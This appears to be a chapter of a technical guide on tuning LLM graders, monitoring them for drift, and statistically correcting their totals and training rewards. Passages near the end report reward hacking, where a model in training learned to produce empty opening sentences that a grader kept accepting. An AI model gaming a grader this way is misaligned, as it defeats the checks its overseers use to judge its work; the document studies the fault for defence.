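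A test set from the same batch can still overstate how well a grader will perform on later material. Chu, Li and colleagues describe GradeOpt in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*. In GradeOpt, a language model rewrites a grading rubric after analyzing its own errors. They gave it schoolteachers' answers to questions about teaching mathematics, using 70% of the answers for tuning, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. To limit overfitting, GradeOpt stops after two consecutive rounds without improvement on the validation answers. They then tried the rewritten rubrics for two questions on answers from new teachers, with more than 1,200 answers per question.

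| Rubric | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new teachers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question 1, original rubric | 85% | 67% |
| Question 1, rewritten | 92% | 70% |
| Question 1, rewritten again with 100 new labels | – | 78% |
| Question 2, original rubric | 72% | 75% |
| Question 2, rewritten | 91% | 82% |

Overfitting does not explain most of the 22-point fall on the first question, because accuracy with the original rubric also fell by 18 points. The new answers were harder for the grader. But the benefit of rewriting the rubric also shrank, from 7 points to 3 on the first question and from 19 to 7 on the second. Chance may explain part of this decrease, because the original test sets had only about 50 answers per question. The extra 100 labels recovered some of the lost accuracy, so it is sensible to collect a small batch of new labels whenever the material changes.

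### Criteria that change during grading

People's standards can also change while they write corrections. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several checks for each, and asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the checks that best match the user's marks. The outputs were lists of names and other entities that a language model had extracted from tweets.

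Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them began by failing every output that contained anything other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

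If a team tunes a grader on labels from before and after a criterion changed, some of the labels contradict each other and no rubric can match them all. The team can fix this by relabeling the affected items whenever a criterion changes, but this is practical only if it recorded which version of the rubric each label followed. Reading some outputs before deciding on the criteria also helps. One participant who had skipped this step said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

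The study was small and covered one task, so it doesn't show how common or large the drift is elsewhere. But it illustrates a weakness of corrections given without reasons. One participant wanted the tool to leave out any entity that appeared as a hashtag, while another wanted to keep the entity and remove only the # symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the symbol. More marks could not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

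Transluce, a research organisation that makes the transcript-analysis software Docent, built a "rubric refinement agent" that tries to settle such questions by asking the user. The user describes a behaviour such as cheating, and the agent reads a sample of transcripts, proposes a rubric with a decision procedure, and asks about unclear cases. The user answers in ordinary language or points to verdicts they disagree with, and the agent revises the rubric until it is ready to run on the whole collection.

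Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as a primary workflow, and keeps the documentation for it only for people with existing rubrics. It now points users to a plugin that drafts an analysis plan, which they can review and edit directly. Transluce's notice of the change gives no reason for it, so the notice isn't evidence that refinement produced bad graders. The documentation also doesn't report any test showing that refinement improved graders.

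### How Netflix tuned its graders

Netflix has tested short explanations of why it recommends a title, based on something the member has watched. A language model writes them, and LLM graders check them before members see them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. During the tests, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

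Netflix's writing experts wrote guidelines for human raters, and these also served as the graders' first rubrics. The company then collected about 900 explanations with human labels. The experts wrote some to cover known faults, a language model supplied some borderline cases, and the rest came from the explanation system. Raters marked each one pass or fail and wrote a reason for every fail. About 54% failed, a much higher share than in the system's normal output, because the tuning required many failed examples.

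The company tuned one grader for each of three criteria that every explanation must meet. (It keeps the criteria confidential.) For each grader, the procedure splits the labelled items into training, validation and test sets and repeats this loop:

1. The grader labels the training and validation items with the current rubric and gives a reason for each label.
2. The procedure scores the rubric on the validation items and saves it if the score is the best so far. If every measure is already good enough, the loop ends.
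3. It collects the items on which the grader's label differs from the human one.
4. For items that both the grader and the rater failed, a second model compares their reasons. Items with different reasons join the collection.
5. A third model reads the rubric and the collected items and writes a new rubric for the next round.

After a set number of rounds, the saved rubric with the best validation score wins.

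Step 4 catches right verdicts given for wrong reasons. Suppose an explanation gives away a plot twist and also describes a thriller as heartwarming. The rater fails it for the twist and the grader fails it for the tone. The labels agree, but the grader may well pass the next explanation that gives away a twist if its tone is suitable. Netflix also sends the grader's reason back to the writing model as an instruction for revision, so the model would correct the tone of this explanation and leave the twist in.

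The validation score in step 2 is

score = 3 × (share of bad explanations rejected) + (share of good explanations passed) + (share of bad explanations rejected for the right reason).

Kong and colleagues call the first share specificity because they treat "pass" as the positive label. It has triple weight because members see a bad explanation if the grader passes it, while a good one that the grader rejects is only revised or dropped. Suppose one rubric rejects 90% of bad explanations, 80% for the right reason, and passes 80% of good ones. Its score is 2.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 4.3. Another rejects 85%, 75% for the right reason, and passes 95% of good ones, so its score is 2.55 + 0.75 + 0.95 = 4.25. The first rubric scores higher, although the second would make fewer errors on an evenly split set.

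The procedure relies on the model that compares reasons. Trained raters judged 300 pairs of reasons, and the model's judgments matched theirs 98.6% of the time. But Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the 300 pairs had different reasons. If only a few did, a model that always answered "same reason" would have scored nearly as well. The comparing model also comes from the same family as the grader, so the two may make the same errors.

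To test whether reasons helped, Netflix ran the same loop without step 4, so the rewriting model saw the items with wrong labels but not the reasons. It ran each version eight times, with a different random split of the labelled items each time, and measured the results on the test set.

| Criterion | Tuning on labels only | Tuning on labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First | Rejected fewer bad explanations than the version with reasons | Rejected more bad explanations, but passed fewer good ones |
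| Second | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Third | Every rewrite did badly, so the original rubric stayed in place | Rejected more bad explanations, more often for the right reason, and passed slightly more good ones |

On the second criterion, the original rubric was already close to the best possible score. The third criterion gave the most informative result, because the label-only rewrites made the grader much worse at rejecting bad explanations, and only keeping the best saved version prevented harm. The eight runs reshuffled the same 900 or so items, so they are weaker evidence than runs on eight separate datasets would be. Kong and colleagues didn't compare their method with other published methods for optimising prompts.

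### Monitoring the graders for drift

New titles, new recommendation methods and changing standards can all make a tuned grader less reliable, so Netflix sampled about 300 explanations for human review each week of the live test. Every weekly sample had the same proportions of explanations that had passed without revision, passed after revision or been dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters labelled each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. Netflix also added the new labels to the data available for future tuning.

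Netflix scored the grader and each rater against the majority label. On each of the three measures, the grader had to satisfy

grader's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

If three raters score 86%, 90% and 94%, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the grader must reach 82%, two standard deviations below the average. In a week of harder items, the raters might score 72%, 82% and 92%, which lowers the minimum to 62%. The rule avoids penalizing the grader for items that people also find difficult. Netflix applied it separately to new titles, where problems were likely to appear first.

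If the raters become careless, they disagree more, the flexible minimum falls, and a worse grader passes. The standard deviation is also only a rough estimate, because it comes from three scores. However, each rater helps decide the majority label, which raises the raters' scores and makes the test somewhat stricter for the grader. A team copying this rule could add a fixed minimum to guard against careless raters.

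A score below the minimum on any measure was supposed to start a new round of tuning. A person would have to approve the new rubric before it went live, and the company would keep the old one in case of trouble. During the five-week test, which covered tens of millions of members, the graders stayed above the minimum every week, so no re-tuning took place. The automatic process that creates a new rubric after drift is detected is therefore untested in live use.

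The people reading the weekly samples found problems that didn't show up in the scores. Some explanations compared stand-up specials based on shared tags and ignored their very different cultural contexts. Others met all three criteria but were confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts edit the guidelines by hand and tune the affected graders again. Raters and graders work from the same guidelines, so one edit changes the standard for both and avoids some of the contradictions that criteria drift would otherwise cause.

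### Letting the grader ask an expert

GradeHITL extends GradeOpt by asking a human expert about the rubric. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested it with GPT-4o in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*. They used 1,376 answers that teachers had given to six questions, 80% for tuning and 20% for testing. Experts had graded each answer on a three-point scale.

The grader first marks the answers used for tuning. A model then writes questions about unclear rubric terms or particular answers, and the expert receives the questions linked to the grader's least confident marks. The system tests each reply and keeps those that lead to correct marks. A selector, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the replies most likely to help with a given set of errors. The model then adds rules to the rubric and tests the new versions. It never changes the experts' original text, which limits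 how far a bad rewrite can depart from it.

The table averages the results over the six questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | 62.2% | 0.37 |
| GradeOpt, without questions to an expert | 79.5% | 0.60 |
| GradeHITL, replies chosen at random | 79.5% | 0.63 |
| GradeHITL, replies chosen by the trained selector | 82.0% | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the rubric with graded answers, which GradeOpt also does. The questions and replies added 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, or about 7 of roughly 275 test answers. They added nothing when the system chose the replies at random. GradeHITL was more accurate than GradeOpt on all six questions, so the gain may be real. But each question had only about 46 test answers, so a 2-point difference is a single answer. The expert's share of the gain is also uncertain, because a language model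 answered the questions the expert didn't get to.

### RAND's case for a plain rubric

The research organisation RAND found little benefit from elaborate prompts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, started with a single rubric containing the instructions, the task and a description of each score. They compared it with several alternatives:

- A model rewrote the rubric in more detail, using a sample of questions but no graded answers.
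- The grader scored separate criteria or items, and a program combined the results.
- An optimiser called DSPy searched for the prompt with the lowest error on a set of synthetic answers.

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on four sets of expert-graded material. Each figure is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Material | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate criteria or items | Optimised prompt |
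|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

The single rubric matched or beat the alternatives, apart from differences small enough to be noise. Results were broadly similar for the other four models. The largest exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying to check items separately with small models or long lists of criteria.

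Some of the failures look more like broken prompts than slightly worse ones. On the DNA task, four models had the same error, 18.8%, with their optimised prompts. That could happen if each model gave nearly every transcript the same score. Counting how often each model gave each score would show whether it did.

### Why the studies disagree

Netflix and GradeHITL tuned their graders on human labels, while RAND's optimiser used synthetic answers. One model wrote those answers to match a target score, another checked them, and an expert corrected labels that looked wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser learned features of these answers that real answers lack. RAND's results are therefore good evidence against optimising on synthetic data, but they don't show what happens when a team tunes a grader on human corrections.

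The graders' initial accuracy also differed. RAND's single rubrics came from the benchmarks' creators, and GPT-4.1's average error with them was already between 4% and 13%. GradeHITL's initial prompt produced wrong grades on 38% of answers. In Netflix's study, tuning helped on two criteria and made no difference on a third, where the original rubric was already nearly perfect.

GradeHITL and RAND both used GPT-4o, so the age of the models doesn't explain their disagreement. The safeguards may explain part of it. Netflix kept the old rubric unless a new one did better on human-labelled items, and GradeHITL didn't change the experts' text. RAND's rewriting model could restructure the whole rubric, and nothing checked the result against human scores before the final test.

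It makes sense to start with one plain rubric and test it against human labels. If it already does well, rewriting it can help only a little. If it makes many errors with a common cause, editing it by hand is the easiest fix to try. Automatic rewriting is worthwhile when there are too many causes to fix by hand and enough labels to set some aside for testing.

### Retraining on a known fault

Retraining suits a fault that a team can describe precisely and reproduce in large numbers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied graders that mark an answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference solution. Many accepted answers with no content, such as a generic opening line with no solution after it. The researchers noticed the fault when a model in training began to produce only such openings because the grader kept rewarding them.

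The researchers created training examples to teach the grader to reject empty answers. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. That sentence usually restates the task, so they labelled all 20,000 "incorrect". They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined 180,000 examples. They tested it on questions from five datasets, using ten empty answers that did not appear in the added examples.

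| Grader | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training on graded answers removed most of the fault, and the 20,000 targeted examples removed most of the rest. Adding so many "incorrect" labels could have made the grader reject good answers too, so Zhao and colleagues tested it on 500 answers that people had graded. Its agreement with the human grades barely changed.

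People recognised one pattern and found an easy way to produce 20,000 examples of it, with labels that were almost certainly right, instead of writing each correction themselves. That is much harder for a fault such as misjudging rudeness, where someone has to decide each label. For such tasks, retraining depends on real corrections, like the 796 teacher-graded answers that CHiLLER needed for one exam. Retraining also fixes only the fault shown in the examples. Zhao and colleagues trained on empty openings and left misleading phrases at the end of an answer to future work. A team that switches to a different base model has to repeat the training and the tests.

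### Using the grader's feedback to revise outputs

Netflix's graders also guide revisions. When a grader rejects an explanation, the writing model gets the reason and tries again, up to three times. More explanations pass with each attempt, but the same grader decides whether they pass, so the rising pass rate doesn't prove that the explanations are improving. Testing whether they improve requires a measure that doesn't depend on the grader.

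In Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, a model converted pictures of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. The same model then graded each result with a score and a list of errors, and used the list to revise its output. It did this seven times. Kim compared every version with a reference table, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that the model did not see while converting or grading.

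On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the seven revisions. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from other types of documents, the average hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Some of the grader's complaints were wrong when judged against the reference tables. In one case, the converter had correctly put a section heading in an ordinary cell of the first column. The grader called this an error, and the converter then stretched the heading across the whole row. Kim examined 48 complaints with the help of a language model. Similarity fell after 13 of the 16 mistaken complaints that the converter acted on, and rose after 11 of the 12 valid ones. Kim also relabelled the complaints without seeing the model's labels. By these labels, similarity fell after 13 of 20 mistaken complaints that the converter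 acted on.

A control experiment suggests that asking the converter to revise caused the damage, although the results above seem to point to mistaken feedback. Kim ran the loop again without the grader's comments, telling the converter only to improve its previous output. On the 99 tables that completed both versions, average similarity fell by 0.012 both with and without the comments. The request alone was enough to make the converter alter tables that were already right. Mistaken comments may have affected which tables changed and how, but they didn't add to the average loss.

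In a further test without comments, Kim told the converter to keep its previous output unless the picture clearly showed an error. This cut the share of financial tables with severe damage from 3.6% to 0.8% but didn't raise average quality. On the financial tables, choosing the version with the highest grader score gave worse results on average than keeping the first version. The grader often gave different versions of a table the same score, and its rankings changed when it scored them again. A team that uses a grader to guide revisions should keep the first output for comparison and accept a revision only when a separate check, such as a human label or a comparison with the source, shows that it is better.

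## Correcting totals and rewards when single labels stay wrong

Even a well-tuned grader gets some labels wrong. If a team needs only an average, such as the share of answers that are correct, it can correct that average without finding out which labels are wrong, as long as it knows how often the grader errs in each direction. In the example of 10,000 agent transcripts, these error rates were enough to turn 585 flags into an estimate of 100 faulty transcripts. Jain and colleagues' regression for lenient graders relies on the same idea.

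That example assumed the team knew the error rates exactly. In practice, the team estimates them from a limited number of human labels, and the corrected average can be much less certain than the raw one.

### Working back from sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a grader marks answers as correct or incorrect, and "correct" is the positive label. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The grader passes most of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones, so

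observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 0.60, θ, the share of answers that are correct, is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader passes 450 of them and 150 of the 500 incorrect ones. That makes 600 passes, which matches the observed rate.

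Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM graders. This grader's raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of error cancel.

The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, that is, if the grader passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It can also give impossible results. This grader should pass at least 30% of any batch, so an observed pass rate of 25% gives a negative estimate. The paper sets negative estimates to zero, but a team should also check whether the grader's error rates have changed.

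The method can also be used on scales with several grades, but it then needs the probability of each grader label for each true grade. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 conference papers with six possible grades, the grader favoured the middle ones. It labelled 312 papers "weak accept" when the true count was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true count was 300, and the correction changed the count from 322 to 280, which was almost as far off. Six grades require 36 rates, and the 200 labelled papers gave only rough estimates of them.

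### The interval and the choice of items to label

The uncertainty in the corrected rate has three sources: the sample of graded answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. If the grader labels n answers, and people have labelled m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct ones to measure the grader, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

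where p is the observed pass rate, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The paper also adjusts the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable for small samples.

Suppose the grader in the example labels 1,000 answers and people have labelled 100 of each kind. The corrected interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. The interval around the raw pass rate is much narrower, from 0.57 to 0.63, but it doesn't contain the true rate. Grading a million more answers would narrow the corrected interval only to about 0.41 to 0.59, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

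The paper simulated this grader 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw ones almost never did, except at a few rates. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced bias for all six chatbots. The intervals averaged between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, too wide to rank chatbots of similar quality.

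A team can narrow the interval by choosing how many items of each kind to label. When sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, the best ratio is about

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

The paper suggests first labelling about ten items of each kind to get rough error rates for this formula. With 200 labels in the example, the formula assigns 107 to incorrect answers and 93 to correct ones, which is close to an equal split. The split matters more when one kind is rare. For the 10,000 transcripts, where "faulty" is the positive label, the formula assigns 184 labels to clean transcripts and 16 to faulty ones, because a small error in specificity, multiplied by 9,900 clean transcripts, changes the estimate a lot.

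Even with this split, the interval around the estimate of 100 faulty transcripts runs from 0 to about 470. People also don't know which transcripts are faulty before they read them, so finding 16 may take far more than 200 readings.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the fact that

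average human label = average grader label + average of (human label − grader label).

The first term on the right is the grader's average label on the large set. The second is the average human label minus the average grader label on a small random sample that both have labelled. Suppose the grader passes 60% of the large set, and in a sample of 200 answers it passes 120 while people pass 100. The average gap is (100 − 120)/200 = −0.10, so the estimated pass rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

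The method also works for scores. If a grader gives essays an average of 7.2 out of 10 and scores a random sample of them 0.5 points higher on average than people do, the corrected average is 6.7.

PPI is unbiased even with a poor grader, but the gap may then vary so much from item to item that the team would do better to ignore the grader. A tuned version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain average of the human labels. The best weight on PPI is

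λ = Cov(human, grader) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(grader)],

where n is the number of items with human labels and N the number with only grader labels. A grader whose labels are unrelated to the human ones gets a weight of zero. The team has to estimate λ from its own data, which adds some error when it has few human labels.

The next table compares the methods on the running example, which has 200 human labels and 1,000 answers that only the grader has labelled. The last column lists what must be true for each estimate to be unbiased.

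| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Assumption |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Grader's average alone | 0.60 | ±0.03 | The grader's two kinds of error cancel |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.07 | The labelled answers have the same share correct as the rest |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | ±0.10 | The grader has the same two rates on both sets |
| PPI | 0.50 | ±0.07 | The average gap is the same on both sets |
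| Tuned PPI | 0.50 | ±0.06 | Both the gap and the share correct are the same |

Correcting with the grader's sensitivity and specificity gives a wider margin of error than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the grader and not to estimate the share of correct answers directly. If the 200 labels are a random sample of the answers in question, tuned PPI is clearly better.

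### When the material or the grader's behaviour changes

Teams often reuse human labels from an earlier batch, which makes the assumptions in the table matter more than the margins. Suppose only 25% of the earlier answers were correct and the grader would have passed 45%, so the average gap was −0.20. On a new batch where 50% are correct and the grader passes 60%, PPI with the old gap gives 0.40. The correction from sensitivity and specificity still gives 0.50, because neither rate depends on how many answers are correct.

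*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared five estimators, keeping the true rate in the new batch at 0.5 while varying the rate in the labelled batch from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased. This correction is therefore useful for a team whose labelled set deliberately contains extra faults, provided the grader is as accurate on those faults as on the ones in ordinary traffic.

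The correction fails when the grader's own error rates change. Suppose the new answers contain more obvious mistakes, so specificity is really 0.8. Half the answers are still correct, and the observed pass rate is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. A team that still uses the old specificity of 0.7 gets

(0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25/0.60 = 0.42.

The grader has become more accurate and its raw pass rate is only 5 points too high, but the corrected rate is 8 points too low. PPI with the old gap would also give a wrong rate, 0.45. A new random sample of human labels would fix either method.

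Without new labels, the team can at least report a range for the true rate. If specificity could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, an observed rate of 0.55 is consistent with a true rate from 0.42 to 0.50. When error rates differ between known groups, such as short and long answers, the team can correct each group separately and combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood instead, and includes a version for graders whose reliability varies across kinds of output.

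The grader's error rates can also change with the model being graded. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give an extreme example. A grader answers yes-or-no questions and marks a model correct whenever the model's answer matches its own. Several better models correctly answer every question the grader gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The grader counts each extra right answer as a mistake, so it ranks the best model last. A correction based on the grader's error rates for one model would not restore the correct order.

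### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any unbiased correction can gain from a grader. They considered yes-or-no labels and a random sample of items that people have labelled. If ρ is the correlation between human and grader labels, the grader can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many more items it grades. They also proved that if the grader agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half. The grader can then save at most half the human labels.

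In the running example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels combined with the grader's labels give an estimate at most as precise as 320 human labels alone would. High agreement doesn't guarantee that a team will need far fewer human labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 95% of the correct answers and rejects 45% of the incorrect ones. The grader agrees with people 90% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.18, so a team that would need 1,000 human labels without the grader would still need more than 820 with it.

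On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, it was always below two. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped somewhat. The graders date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit depends on the grader's strength relative to the model it evaluates. It therefore also applies when a new grader evaluates an equally strong new model.

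Savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong grader evaluates a weak model. If the grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, from October 2026, tested whether it is better to spend human labels on measuring a grader or on checking answers directly. It used the correction from sensitivity and specificity. If s is the grader's sensitivity and α the share of wrong answers it passes, then, for the same precision,

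direct labels needed / grader labels needed = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²,

where "grader labels" means the human labels needed to measure the grader. The grader saves labels if this ratio is above 1. In the running example, it is 0.63.

Eight models checked each other's answers, making 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only six pairs had a ratio above 1. On the image benchmark MMMU-Pro, no pair did. The best ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

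The ratio also excludes the cost of running the grader. For the six favourable pairs, using the grader saved money overall only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. The real costs would be higher, because the comparison assumes people can find the right number of correct and incorrect answers without extra reading.

Despite these results, most graders may still be useful for estimating accuracy. With a random sample, tuned PPI should need no more labels than direct checking, apart from the effect of error in estimating its weight. But for most of these pairs, it would probably have saved only a modest number of labels.

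The choice of method can matter a lot when faults are rare. Reading about 380 random transcripts would estimate the 1% fault rate in the earlier example to within roughly one percentage point. Tuned PPI would need about 330 for the same margin, but the correction from sensitivity and specificity would need more than 3,500.

Using the evaluated model's stated confidence to choose audit items can also somewhat reduce the number of labels needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* divided GPT-5.5's answers into confidence bands and drew 200 audit items from the bands in proportion to their size. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing equally from each band raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in one or two bands.

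All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose people wrongly reject 5% of correct answers and wrongly accept 10% of incorrect ones. They would pass 86.5% of answers from a model that is 90% accurate, and more labels of the same quality would not move the result towards 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that the same formula can correct for human error if experts have established the correct labels for a separate set of answers. When a team also uses fallible human labels to measure a grader, the correction assumes that people and the grader err independently. This assumption fails when both accept the same wrong answers because they are persuasive.

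### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Many teams use a corrected average to decide whether one group or model differs from another. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how grader errors affect such decisions. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on the reference labels. With small models, about half did.

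In tests, two statistical corrections that use human labels each reduced false findings to about the rate that the statistical test allows. But they also increased the share of real differences that the analysis missed by as much as 60 percentage points.

In the running example, models A and B have true pass rates of 50% and 60%, but the grader passes 60% and 66% of their answers. With 1,000 answers each, the raw difference of 6 points has a margin of about ±4, so it is statistically significant. If the team corrects each rate with a separate set of 200 human labels, the estimated difference becomes the correct 10 points, but its margin grows to ±14, so the team can't rule out that the models are equally good.

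The raw result looks more decisive, but it relies on the grader having the same error rates for both models. If model B were also 50% accurate and the grader passed 42% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, the grader would again pass 66%, even though the models were equally accurate. The correction protects against this false finding but widens the margin. If the team has good evidence that the grader's error rates are the same for both models, it can pool the human labels to narrow the margin.

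Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave false findings in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when human and LLM labels were mixed without a correction. A team that mainly wants to avoid false findings may therefore do best with human labels alone. However, 100 labels are enough to detect only large differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall.

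A team should also choose its grader and prompt before seeing the comparison. Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

### Correcting rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, each label becomes a reward, and training depends on the average effect of many rewards. The same algebra can therefore correct them. If the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected reward is

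corrected reward = (grader's reward + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass earns 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and a fail earns −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average. An incorrect answer passes 30% of the time and earns 0 on average. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers match those from a perfect grader.

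Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a "backward" correction. They also propose a "forward" correction, which reweights the training updates and needs only the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. They estimate that share during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Such a checker might reject 12/36 when the answer key says 1/3. Both corrections improved the results of training on mathematics, but models learned faster with the forward one, which also coped better with high error rates.

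A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) can cancel out the backward correction. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers pass, the raw rewards of 1 and 0 become +1 and −1, and so do the corrected rewards of 1.17 and −0.5.

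El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, solve this by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. In one test, a small Llama model learned school mathematics from a reward model that rejected about 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of incorrect ones. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the Llama model's final accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, the gains for two small models were 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points.

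It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from removing bias. With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every reward difference by the same number (1.67 in the running example). A team could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so a fair test would also tune both settings in the uncorrected run. In one experiment with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. Stronger updates could explain why the corrected rewards did better than perfect ones, but removing bias can't.

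The results with ordinary GRPO also suggest that the runs vary a lot. The plain correction should cancel out there and leave accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with another. Random variation between runs is a likelier explanation than El Mansouri and colleagues' interpretation that the plain correction is insufficient. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction, which is within the size of that variation.

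### When the trained model exploits the grader

Reward correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same during training. But training changes the answers, and it favours whichever kind the grader rewards most. Zhao and colleagues' model, for example, learned to write empty openings because the grader accepted them. Suppose the grader in the running example passes every such opening:

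| Kind of answer | Chance of a pass | Average raw reward | Average corrected reward | Correct reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 30% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Empty opening | 100% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0 |

An empty opening gets a higher reward than a correct answer both before and after the correction. The correction scales and shifts all rewards in the same way, so it can't change which kind of answer gets the highest reward.

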